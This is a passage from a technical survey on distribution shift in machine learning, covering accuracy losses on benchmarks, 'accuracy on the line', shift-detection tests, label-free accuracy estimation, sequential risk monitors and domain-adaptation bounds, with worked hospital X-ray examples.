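| Sepsis within six hours | Length of hospital stay | −6.1 points |
| Diabetes | Race | −4.5 points |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 points |

The median loss over all 15 TableShift tasks is 5.1 points. This is not an estimate of the loss on tabular data in general, because TableShift included a task only if good models showed a significant gap.

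Across the tasks and 19 kinds of model, accuracy before the shift and the change in class frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after it. Methods designed for label shift did not remove this pattern, and the shifts need not be prior probability shifts, as the hospital B example showed. According to TableShift, almost all real shifts are probably an unknown mixture of types. In the tables that Liu and colleagues studied, conditional shift was the largest component.

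Newer models have not solved the problem. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, tested a neural network trained on many synthetic tables. On nine data sets from TableShift and from Liu and colleagues' collection, XGBoost was more accurate than this network under both concept shift and covariate shift, though its lead was smaller under covariate shift. The two types of shift were tested on different data sets, so some of that difference may come from the tasks.

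Hospitals have seen similar losses with a product already in use. Epic, an American medical-records company, supplies a score that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The score triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Differences between the patients may explain part of the discrepancy, but differences in how sepsis was defined and how successful warnings were counted may also contribute.

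### Accuracy on the line

On the rebuilt test sets, models' accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the original test sets. Miller and colleagues tested this pattern much more widely. They trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on the training distribution and on a shifted one. The relationship between the two accuracies was often close to linear.

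The line is straightest on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a by Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale suits accuracies because it has no upper limit. Recht and colleagues list seven representative CIFAR-10 models, whose losses range from 2.9 to 12.5 percentage points but are all between 0.42 and 0.47 on the probit scale.

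R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains. Miller and colleagues found these values:

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
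| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data, but not off it. Anyone who improved accuracy on the original data could therefore expect an improvement on the shifted data too. A model on the line can still lose accuracy under the shift, and fitting the line takes labelled data from the shifted distribution.

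Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

a = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

So Φ⁻¹(a) is a linear function of s on both test sets, and the two probit accuracies are therefore linear functions of each other. If the shift only raises the average difficulty, every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale, much as the seven CIFAR-10 models did. Recht and colleagues present this account as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers.

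Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes in high dimensions. The shift may rescale the class means and the noise, and push the means in a random direction. In high dimensions, that direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one a given classifier relies on, so the push has little effect on any of the classifiers. The proof fails if an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the classifiers, or if some classifiers have learned about the shift from other data.

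It also fails if the shift changes the data's spread more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. R² was only 0.44 when they added noise of equal strength in every direction, but rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images.

### Where the line weakens or reverses

On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, but strongly altering the training images reduced it.

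Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied the same data more closely with ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained each network's last layer many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better at the training hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. The effect was small, so they also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features. Among these more varied classifiers, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the training hospitals and then fell.

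Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes over the data and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. They found inverse relationships to some extent in four of five further data sets.

They propose that the cause is a feature that helps on one distribution and misleads on another. Suppose most training pictures of seabirds show water in the background, but many deployment pictures do not. A model that relies more on water will do better on the training distribution and worse in deployment, so someone who picks the model with the highest accuracy on the training distribution may reject the best one for deployment.

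Wrong training labels can reverse the relation between accuracy before and after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with handwritten digits whose colour was weakly linked to the label. The two accuracies rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, one rose as the other fell. The same reversal occurred on a version of FMoW with added label errors. It disappeared when training stopped before the models had memorised the errors.

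*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of 1,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images, balanced across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, on which models with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy do worse. Fine-tuned CLIP models were an exception and improved on both sets together. The researchers deliberately looked for such images, so the result shows that a strong reversal can happen but not how often it does.

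### Imbalance and noise with exact densities

Nobody knows the true distributions behind any of these benchmarks. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial images from known distributions. They used normalising flows, neural networks that turn random noise into images by reversible steps. Because every step is reversible, they could compute the exact probability density of any image.

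The experiment on dataset shift had four steps:

1. Train one flow on each of three classes of animal photographs (cats, dogs and wild animals), and then freeze the flows. They now define P(x|y), and Bayes' rule gives P(y|x).
2. Generate labelled images from the flows and set aside 2,000 of them, with balanced classes and no added noise, as the test set.
3. Draw 5,000 training images, changing either the class frequencies or the images themselves, by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel.
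4. Fine-tune a network that has already learned from ImageNet, and measure its accuracy on the unchanged test set. Repeat with three random seeds.

Only the training data were altered, and the "deployment" data were always clean and balanced. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the noise level is the standard deviation of the noise on that scale. The last column gives accuracy on images held back from the altered training set.

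| Class frequencies in training | Noise level | Accuracy on the clean test set | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| 40/35/25 | 0 | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| 70/20/10 | 0 | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Balanced | 0.05 | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| Balanced | 0.10 | 95.7% | 98.0% |
| Balanced | 0.15 | 76.9% | 98.0% |
| 70/20/10 | 0.10 | 95.7% | 99.3% |

Class imbalance lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, while the strongest noise lowered it by about 21. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters far more than its size. They measure size by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as the distributions become more different. They write that the noise and the imbalance had comparable divergences.

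The divergence in the tables measures only differences in class frequencies, so it cannot show whether the noise and the class imbalance were equally large shifts. It reaches 0.29 for the 70/20/10 mix and is about 0.0001 for every balanced run, however strong the noise. The noise changes all 196,608 values in each image, so the divergence between the full image distributions was probably far larger than 0.29. The experiment shows only that the noise tested did more harm than the imbalance tested.

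The 76.9% is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 13 points over the three seeds. The same networks labelled 98.0% of held-back noisy images correctly, so the noisy images still contained enough information to classify them. This counts against Khorasani and colleagues' explanation of the collapse, which is that noise destroys the features a classifier depends on. The networks had learned to recognise animals in noisy images in a way that did not carry over to clean ones. Since the best possible accuracy on the clean images is 99.77%, better training could recover almost all of the lost accuracy.

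The Bayes error of 0.23% also explains why imbalance did so little harm, because nearly every image belongs clearly to one class. Compared with an ideal classifier for balanced classes, one for the 70/20/10 mix multiplies the odds between two classes by at most seven. This can change the label only where the most probable class has a probability below 7/8, which means the chance of error is above 1/8. Since the average chance of error is 0.23%, at most 1.8% of images can be that uncertain (0.0023 / 0.125 = 0.018). Where classes overlap more, a change in class frequencies can reduce accuracy much more, as in hospital A's epidemic.

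The harm from a single shift can also depend on the task. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee measured how often a set of predicted labels contained the true one, which differs from accuracy. This rate fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. It fell sharply for models that relied on transaction numbers, which seldom recur, but only slightly for those that relied on products or organisations.

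### Models with undocumented training data

Large pretrained models complicate these measurements because their pretraining data is huge and often unpublished. An image can differ from the fine-tuning data and still resemble millions of images in the pretraining data. If P_A is unknown, nobody can tell which of its factors has changed.

On PACS, a benchmark with four styles of picture, researchers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that ordinary training reaches 76.0% accuracy on cartoons, 77.1% on sketches, 86.2% on art and 95.9% on photographs. Accuracy is probably highest on photographs because such networks are usually pretrained on ImageNet, so they have already learned from photographs.

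*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the standard domain generalization benchmarks are too easy for large models such as CLIP, possibly because the pretraining data already contain them. It also finds that the image styles within a benchmark differ less than they are supposed to. It instead fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on a wider range of image types and some new classes. A small loss of accuracy on an older benchmark could therefore mean that CLIP is robust, or that there was hardly any shift.

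Pretraining helps more on some datasets than on others. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuned ImageNet models stayed on the usual line for FMoW and the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets, but followed a different line on iWildCam. They suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP, despite its broad training set, does poorly on the specialised images of both iWildCam and FMoW without fine-tuning, and much better with it.

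With language models, researchers can at least control the data for the last stage of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that use a language model's internal signals to recognise malicious prompts. Developers usually test such classifiers on held-back prompts from the data sets used in training. When the researchers held back whole data sets instead, the accuracy of a classifier built on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B was 8.4 points lower. They tried seven standard remedies, one of them on a different model, and the effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The signals that mark a prompt as malicious overlapped with those that identify its data set, so removing the data-set signals also damaged the malicious-prompt signals.

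The 8.4-point gap reflects the shift from the classifier's own training prompts to new ones, not how far the new prompts differ from Llama's original training text, which Meta has not published. Llama-3.1-8B is also small for late 2026, and the gap may differ for larger models.

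## Detecting shift and estimating its harm

A deployed classifier's inputs are available immediately, but the true labels often come late or never. The shifts an operator can detect depend on whether the labels are available.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

In the 2012 example where a threshold becomes a band, accuracy falls from 99.5% to 50% while P(x) stays the same. No test on unlabelled inputs can detect such a change, for the following reason:

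1. A test takes the training data and m unlabelled deployment inputs, and either raises an alarm or does not. It may also use a model's predictions on those inputs, but these add nothing new because the model calculates them from the inputs.
2. If the inputs are independent, the probability density of drawing a particular set of them is p_B(x₁) × … × p_B(x_m). P(y|x) does not appear in this product.
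3. If p_B = p_A, the product is therefore the same whether or not P(y|x) has changed, and so is the probability of an alarm.
4. When nothing has changed, that probability is the test's false-alarm rate. It must be the same under concept shift.

A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% therefore detects the band 5% of the time, however many inputs it receives. An accuracy estimate based on unlabelled inputs also has the same distribution in both cases, so it cannot be close to 99.5% in one and close to 50% in the other.

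A change in P(x) is enough to detect a shift but not to calculate the new accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined from the training distribution and the deployment inputs only if an assumption about the shift leaves one possible P(y|x) in deployment. For hospital A's epidemic X-rays, for instance, a method that estimates accuracy correctly under covariate shift is wrong under prior probability shift.

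Labels remove this limit if the test examines inputs and labels together. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used 20 artificial data streams from five families, in which P(x) is fixed and P(y|x) changes. Tests that compared one feature at a time detected nothing in four families, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a flaw in the program that generated it. Tests on the joint distribution of features and labels detected the change in all five. A test that included the label but still compared each column separately missed the change in two families, because it cannot detect a change in how the columns are related.

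### Comparing two samples of inputs

When P(x) changes, a two-sample test can detect it. The test measures the difference between a sample of training inputs and a sample of deployment inputs, and signals a shift if a difference that large would be rare without one. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared the main ways of doing this on image data.

The simplest way to detect shift is to test each feature separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in the two samples. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so testing each at the 5% level would give about 39 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a pixel raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/784, or about 0.00006.

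Separate tests cannot detect a change in how features are correlated. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can, because it compares whole inputs using a kernel k, the same kind of similarity measure as in kernel mean matching. If x and x′ are training inputs and z and z′ deployment inputs, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(x, z)].

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when the distributions are the same, and positive when inputs resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source. A permutation test checks whether an observed value is large by pooling the two samples, splitting them at random many times and recalculating the MMD for each split.

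A domain classifier can also serve as a test for shift. The modeller trains it on half of the inputs and checks whether it identifies the source of the other half better than chance. If there is no shift, it gets at least 61 of 100 held-out inputs right less than 2% of the time.

Finally, the modeller can compare the deployed classifier's outputs across datasets. Lipton and colleagues showed that under prior probability shift with an invertible confusion matrix, any change in the class frequencies changes the frequencies of the predicted labels. Under other shifts, the frequencies of the predicted labels can stay the same even when accuracy falls substantially. For example, hospital A's rule labels 20% of images "pneumonia" in both hospitals A and B, although its accuracy is 10.5 points lower in B. Comparing the scores would reveal this shift, since many more patients in hospital B have a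 score of 0.40.

Rabanser and colleagues applied ten kinds of shift to handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. The table shows how often each test detected a shift for different numbers of deployment images.

| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's scores, tested class by class | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
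| Raw pixels, tested one by one | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier's predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

The classifier's scores gave the best results overall and took no extra work to obtain. But detection rates varied widely between shifts. With 100 images, the scores revealed strong noise 63% of the time and weak noise 3% of the time. Even with 10,000 images, they revealed weak noise only 10% of the time. When the team removed some or all examples of one digit or object, a pure prior probability shift, the detection rate was 7% with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. The rate also depended on how many of the images had changed. With 100 images, it was 64% when a shift affected every image and 25% when it affected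 one in ten.

Pullu and colleagues repeated three of this study's tests in 2026: the test on raw pixels, the test on random combinations of pixels, and the test with MMD. They did not repeat the test on the classifier's scores, which had performed best. Across the three tests, their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, and by up to 14 points in single cases.

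They also tried the methods on a 137.5-million-row table from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, after adding artificial labels whose relation to the features changed partway through. The column-by-column test raised an alarm at every position, whether or not there was a change, because some columns resembled identification numbers, which can differ completely between two blocks of rows even if customers behave the same. A fast version of MMD detected the stronger changes 80.4% of the time, with false alarms 3.2% of the time. No test reliably detected the weaker changes, which altered fewer than 0.6% of labels.

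A live system also has to wait for enough inputs to detect shift. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested three open-source monitoring tools on aerial photographs from a new source, on which one classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Detection generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 64 images. If a drone took a photograph every five seconds, filling the larger window would take over five minutes. Methods that judge each photograph individually avoid this wait, but they were only modestly able to distinguish photographs from the old and new sources, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77.

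### Why a detected shift may be harmless

A two-sample test measures evidence that the distributions differ, and this evidence grows with sample size even if the difference is tiny. Suppose the share of hazy images in hospital A rises from 20% to 21% and the share of clear ones falls by the same amount. Accuracy falls by only 0.35 points, but a test on 100,000 images from before the change and 100,000 from after would almost certainly detect the shift.

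Large differences can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects turned by 0 to 175 degrees and tested it on the same objects turned by 180 to 355 degrees. Their tests clearly detected the shift, but accuracy did not fall. They even found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this shift was also harmless.

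To tell whether a shift is harmful, they suggest labelling the inputs that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to deployment and measuring the deployed classifier's accuracy on them. This takes few labels, but accuracy on those inputs may differ from accuracy across deployment as a whole. In hospital B, a domain classifier would pick out the hazy images, on which the old rule is 60% accurate, compared with 76.5% on all patients.

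### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy is its average confidence, the mean probability it gives to the labels it chooses. Hospital A's classifier is 95% confident on clear images, 60% on hazy ones and 90% on dense ones. For hospital B, the average is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 76.5%, which is exactly its accuracy there. For hospital A's epidemic, the average is 85.1%, 8.3 points too high, because P(y|x) has changed.

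Neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the average too high even when P(y|x) is fixed. Garg and colleagues use confidence differently, in a method called average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the classifier's error on held-out labelled data from the training distribution.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of those cases with confidence below it equals the error.
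3. Count the share of unlabelled deployment inputs below the same threshold. This is the estimated error in deployment.

If a model gets 130 of 1,000 held-out cases wrong, the confidence threshold goes just above the 130 least confident cases. If 300 of 1,000 deployment inputs then fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

Another approach is to train two networks that differ only in their random choices, such as their initial weights, and estimate the error rate as the share of deployment inputs on which they disagree. This estimate misses any mistake that both networks make.

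The table shows the average gap between each estimate and the true accuracy, in percentage points. Garg and colleagues first applied temperature scaling to the scores. For the last column, they measured confidence by how concentrated the probabilities were on a few classes.

| Data and shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
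| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| FMoW satellite images, later years and other regions | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects, new subtypes within each class | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence did best in every row, but an error of 18 points on new subtypes is too large to be very useful. Garg and colleagues prove that the method works in a simple model with two features, where one determines the label and the other is correlated with it. Only the correlation changes, so P(y|x) stays the same and this is a covariate shift. If the values of the first feature also move closer to the decision boundary, the method can overestimate accuracy.

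Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods of this kind on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 if the method ranks the models correctly and −1 if it reverses the order. The agreement method they tested, a relative of the disagreement estimate, uses the observation that agreement between models on deployment data is often linearly related to their agreement on training data, as accuracy is.

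| Data set | What differs in deployment | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 (of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| FMoW | Years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
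| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often. On Camelyon17, the models that the agreement method rated highly tended to do worse at the new hospital. This is unsurprising, since Miller and colleagues found that accuracies on Camelyon17 don't follow a linear trend. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, most blond people in the training data are women, so the models label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, which makes confidence a poor guide to accuracy.

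A method can have a high correlation and still estimate accuracy badly. One that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1. It would help someone choose between models but not decide whether the best one was good enough to use.

### Monitoring the error with a bounded false-alarm rate

If some labels arrive, the operator can monitor the error itself, which requires no assumption about the type of shift. But if the operator repeats an ordinary test every week, false alarms accumulate. Independent weekly tests at the 5% level have a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year.

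Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a lower confidence bound that is valid at all times at once:

1. Choose the largest acceptable rise in error, ε, and the largest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, δ.
2. From held-out labelled data, calculate an upper bound U on the error in the training distribution that fails with probability at most δ/2.
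3. After each new label, update a lower bound L on the average error since deployment. The probability that this bound is ever too high is at most δ/2.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as L > U + ε.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the true average error in deployment has never exceeded the training error by more than ε. If both bounds hold, then L ≤ deployment error ≤ training error + ε ≤ U + ε, so there is no alarm. A false alarm can therefore occur only if one of the bounds fails, which has probability at most δ. The guarantee applies to the cases that get labels, so they need to be representative. If a hospital confirmed diagnoses only for patients its classifier had flagged, the monitor would miss a rise in overlooked pneumonia.

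The method is designed to ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and set ε at 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image consistently did enough harm to cause an alarm, although this is probably the easiest distortion for people to cope with.

Because the monitor averages error over the whole period since deployment, it is slow to detect a rise after a long period without problems. Suppose hospital A's error is 13% for its first 10,000 patients and then jumps to 25%, and ε is 5 points. The average error reaches 18% only after another 7,143 patients, and the confidence bounds add more delay.

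As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but the average time to one is at least 1/δ, or 1,000 labels if δ is 0.001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes another method, which on average detects larger rises in loss sooner.

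When labels are expensive, unlabelled inputs can make the bounds tighter. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label the unlabelled inputs and use the few true labels to correct its bias. In the simplest version,

estimated error = error on unlabelled inputs, judged by the second model + (true error − error judged by the second model) on labelled inputs.

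Suppose the second model's labels imply an error of 20% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs they imply 21%, but the true error is 26%, so they understate it by 5 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 20% gives an estimate of 25%. The correction removes the bias however poor the second model is, so the bound on false alarms still holds. A better second model makes the estimate less variable and the alarm earlier.

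In a test on CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the method using only labels at about step 800, while a method using no labels never raised one.

In another test, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with unlabelled data and about step 530 without it, so the unlabelled data shortened the delay only slightly. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would mean longer delays.

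### Error-rate detectors for data streams

Researchers who study data streams developed simpler detectors, which also need labels. One of the best known is the Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004. It works as follows:

1. After each labelled case i, calculate the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Record the values of p and s at the point where p + s was lowest, and call them p_min and s_min.
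3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2 s_min, issue a warning and start storing new cases.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3 s_min, declare a change, retrain the classifier on the stored cases and start again.

Suppose hospital A's error rate is 13% for 1,000 patients and then rises to 25%. Ignoring random variation, p_min is 0.13 and s_min is 0.0106, so the alarm level is 0.162. The warning comes about 100 patients after the change and the alarm after about 220. If the change comes after 10,000 patients instead, the alarm takes about 600 more, because the old cases dilute the new errors. Detectors with adaptive windows reduce this delay by discarding old cases when recent ones look different.

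Late labels add directly to these delays. If they arrive 1,000 patients late, the alarms come after about 1,220 and 1,600 patients.

The Drift Detection Method reacts much faster than the monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas in the same situation, but it gives weaker guarantees. It checks after every label and compares the error with its lowest level so far, so its threshold of three standard deviations does not bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It also doesn't let the user set how much loss is acceptable, so with enough data it will raise an alarm over a rise in error too small to matter.

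### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It can then predict labels for new rows from a labelled table without further training. Monitors based on disagreement between models are hard to use here, because training a second copy would take too much compute.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, create disagreement within a single model instead. Their monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the model's last layers to label a set of known cases correctly while contradicting the model's original predictions on a batch of new cases. If the new cases resemble the known ones, these goals conflict and the loss on the known cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the model can meet both goals and the loss is lower. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is unusually low compared with the losses from repeated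 trials on batches from the training distribution.

Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 14 shifts, with batches of 128 cases, and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table shows their average results for the seven harmful shifts and for the seven harmless ones. TabICL and TabPFN are tabular foundation models.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
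|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest predicted probability | 95% | 45% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

MMD detected most harmful shifts but also raised an alarm on most of the harmless ones. With TabICL, CALD did better, but its advantage over monitoring the highest predicted probability comes entirely from one data set, on which accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. On the other six harmless shifts, CALD avoided false alarms 50% of the time, and the simpler monitor did so 52% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also chose CALD's learning rate for each data set using examples of the shift, which a real user would not have. They report similar average results with a fixed rate.

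False alarms on harmless shifts are hard to avoid. For a fixed labelling rule, accuracy depends on how much of the new data falls where the model makes mistakes, but a monitor of the inputs also reacts to changes elsewhere. CALD's scope excludes pure concept shift and pure prior probability shift.

### Population changes and faulty data pipelines

All these methods assume that the recorded inputs are correct. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a change in the population and a fault in the software that prepares the data can produce the same change in the recorded inputs. Their example is a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, or because the software fails to match some customers to their listening records and enters zero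 for them.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. A company has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 are inactive and 900 are active. 60% of the inactive customers leave, as do 10% of the active ones. A model that predicts leaving only for customers with no recorded activity is 87% accurate. Then a fault sets recorded activity to zero for a random half of all customers. Now 550 customers have no recorded activity, and 105 of them leave, which is 19% instead of 60%. The model's accuracy falls to 51%, but importance weighting estimates it at 73.5% because it assumes that 60% of customers with no recorded activity will still leave.

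The fault is a conditional shift in the recorded data, although the customers have not changed. Retraining would fit the model to the fault, as it would have with the emergency-visit counts that SHIFT flagged at the safety-net hospital.

Leest and colleagues compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs new records with old ones and assumes that each record keeps its old label. They used both to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of leavers it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The table gives each method's average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

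| What changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty matching of records | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the kind of change it assumes. When both changes occurred, assuming that the score had not changed gave an error of 0.06, smaller than either method's error.

Their solution is to reproduce the fault on old data that already have labels. If the software logs which records it failed to match, engineers can set the same fields to zero in the old data, weight the data to represent the current population, and measure the model's performance. They can then repeat the calculation without the fault to see how much performance a repair would recover. In the invented example, this would give the correct figures of 51% and 87%. In experiments on real data with simulated faults, separating the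 two sources of change generally improved both estimates. However, the method can only reproduce faults that engineers can observe.

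## Training and adapting when the type of shift is unknown

Importance weighting and score correction each rely on part of the training distribution staying fixed. A modeller who does not know which part is fixed can try more general methods, but these also rely on assumptions.

### A bound on the deployment error

Much of the theory comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), who bounded the deployment error of a two-class classifier in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every classifier f in a chosen set,

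R_B(f) ≤ R_A(f) + D + J.

D measures how much the inputs differ between A and B. Two classifiers from the set may disagree more often on one than on the other, and D is the largest such difference for any pair. J, the joint error, is the lowest value of R_A(h) + R_B(h) that any single classifier h in the set achieves.

The proof compares f with this best joint classifier h:

1. In B, f can be wrong only where h is wrong or where f and h disagree. So R_B(f) is at most R_B(h) plus their rate of disagreement in B.
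2. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement in A.
3. In A, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most R_A(f) + R_A(h).

Adding these up gives the bound, because R_A(h) + R_B(h) = J.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate D. If a domain classifier misclassifies a share e of an equal mixture of training and deployment inputs, D is roughly 1 − 2e. The table applies the bound to hospital A's rule, using the set of all eight ways of labelling clear, hazy and dense images.

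| | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Error in hospital A | 13% | 13% |
| Difference in inputs, D | 30% | 20% |
| Joint error, J | 36.5% | 24% |
| Upper bound on the new error | 79.5% | 57% |
| Actual new error | 23.5% | 13% |

The bound is loose partly because J includes errors that no classifier could avoid. For hospitals A and B, J equals the sum of the two lowest possible errors, 13% and 23.5%. For A and C, the lowest possible errors add up to 20%, but J is 24%, because calling hazy images pneumonia is right in C and wrong in A. If the set contains the best rule for each hospital, J can exceed the sum only when no single rule is best in both, which requires a conditional shift.

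Nobody can calculate J without deployment labels. Hospital A's unlabelled epidemic X-rays are consistent with both covariate shift and prior probability shift. J is 27.9% if the shift is covariate shift and 31.3% if it is prior probability shift, while D is the same in both cases.

Ben-David and colleagues also give a version of the bound with an explicit term for the difference between the two labelling rules. They focus on the inputs because they "expect the labeling function difference to be small in practice". But in the tabular datasets Liu and colleagues studied, conditional shift was usually the main cause of lost accuracy.

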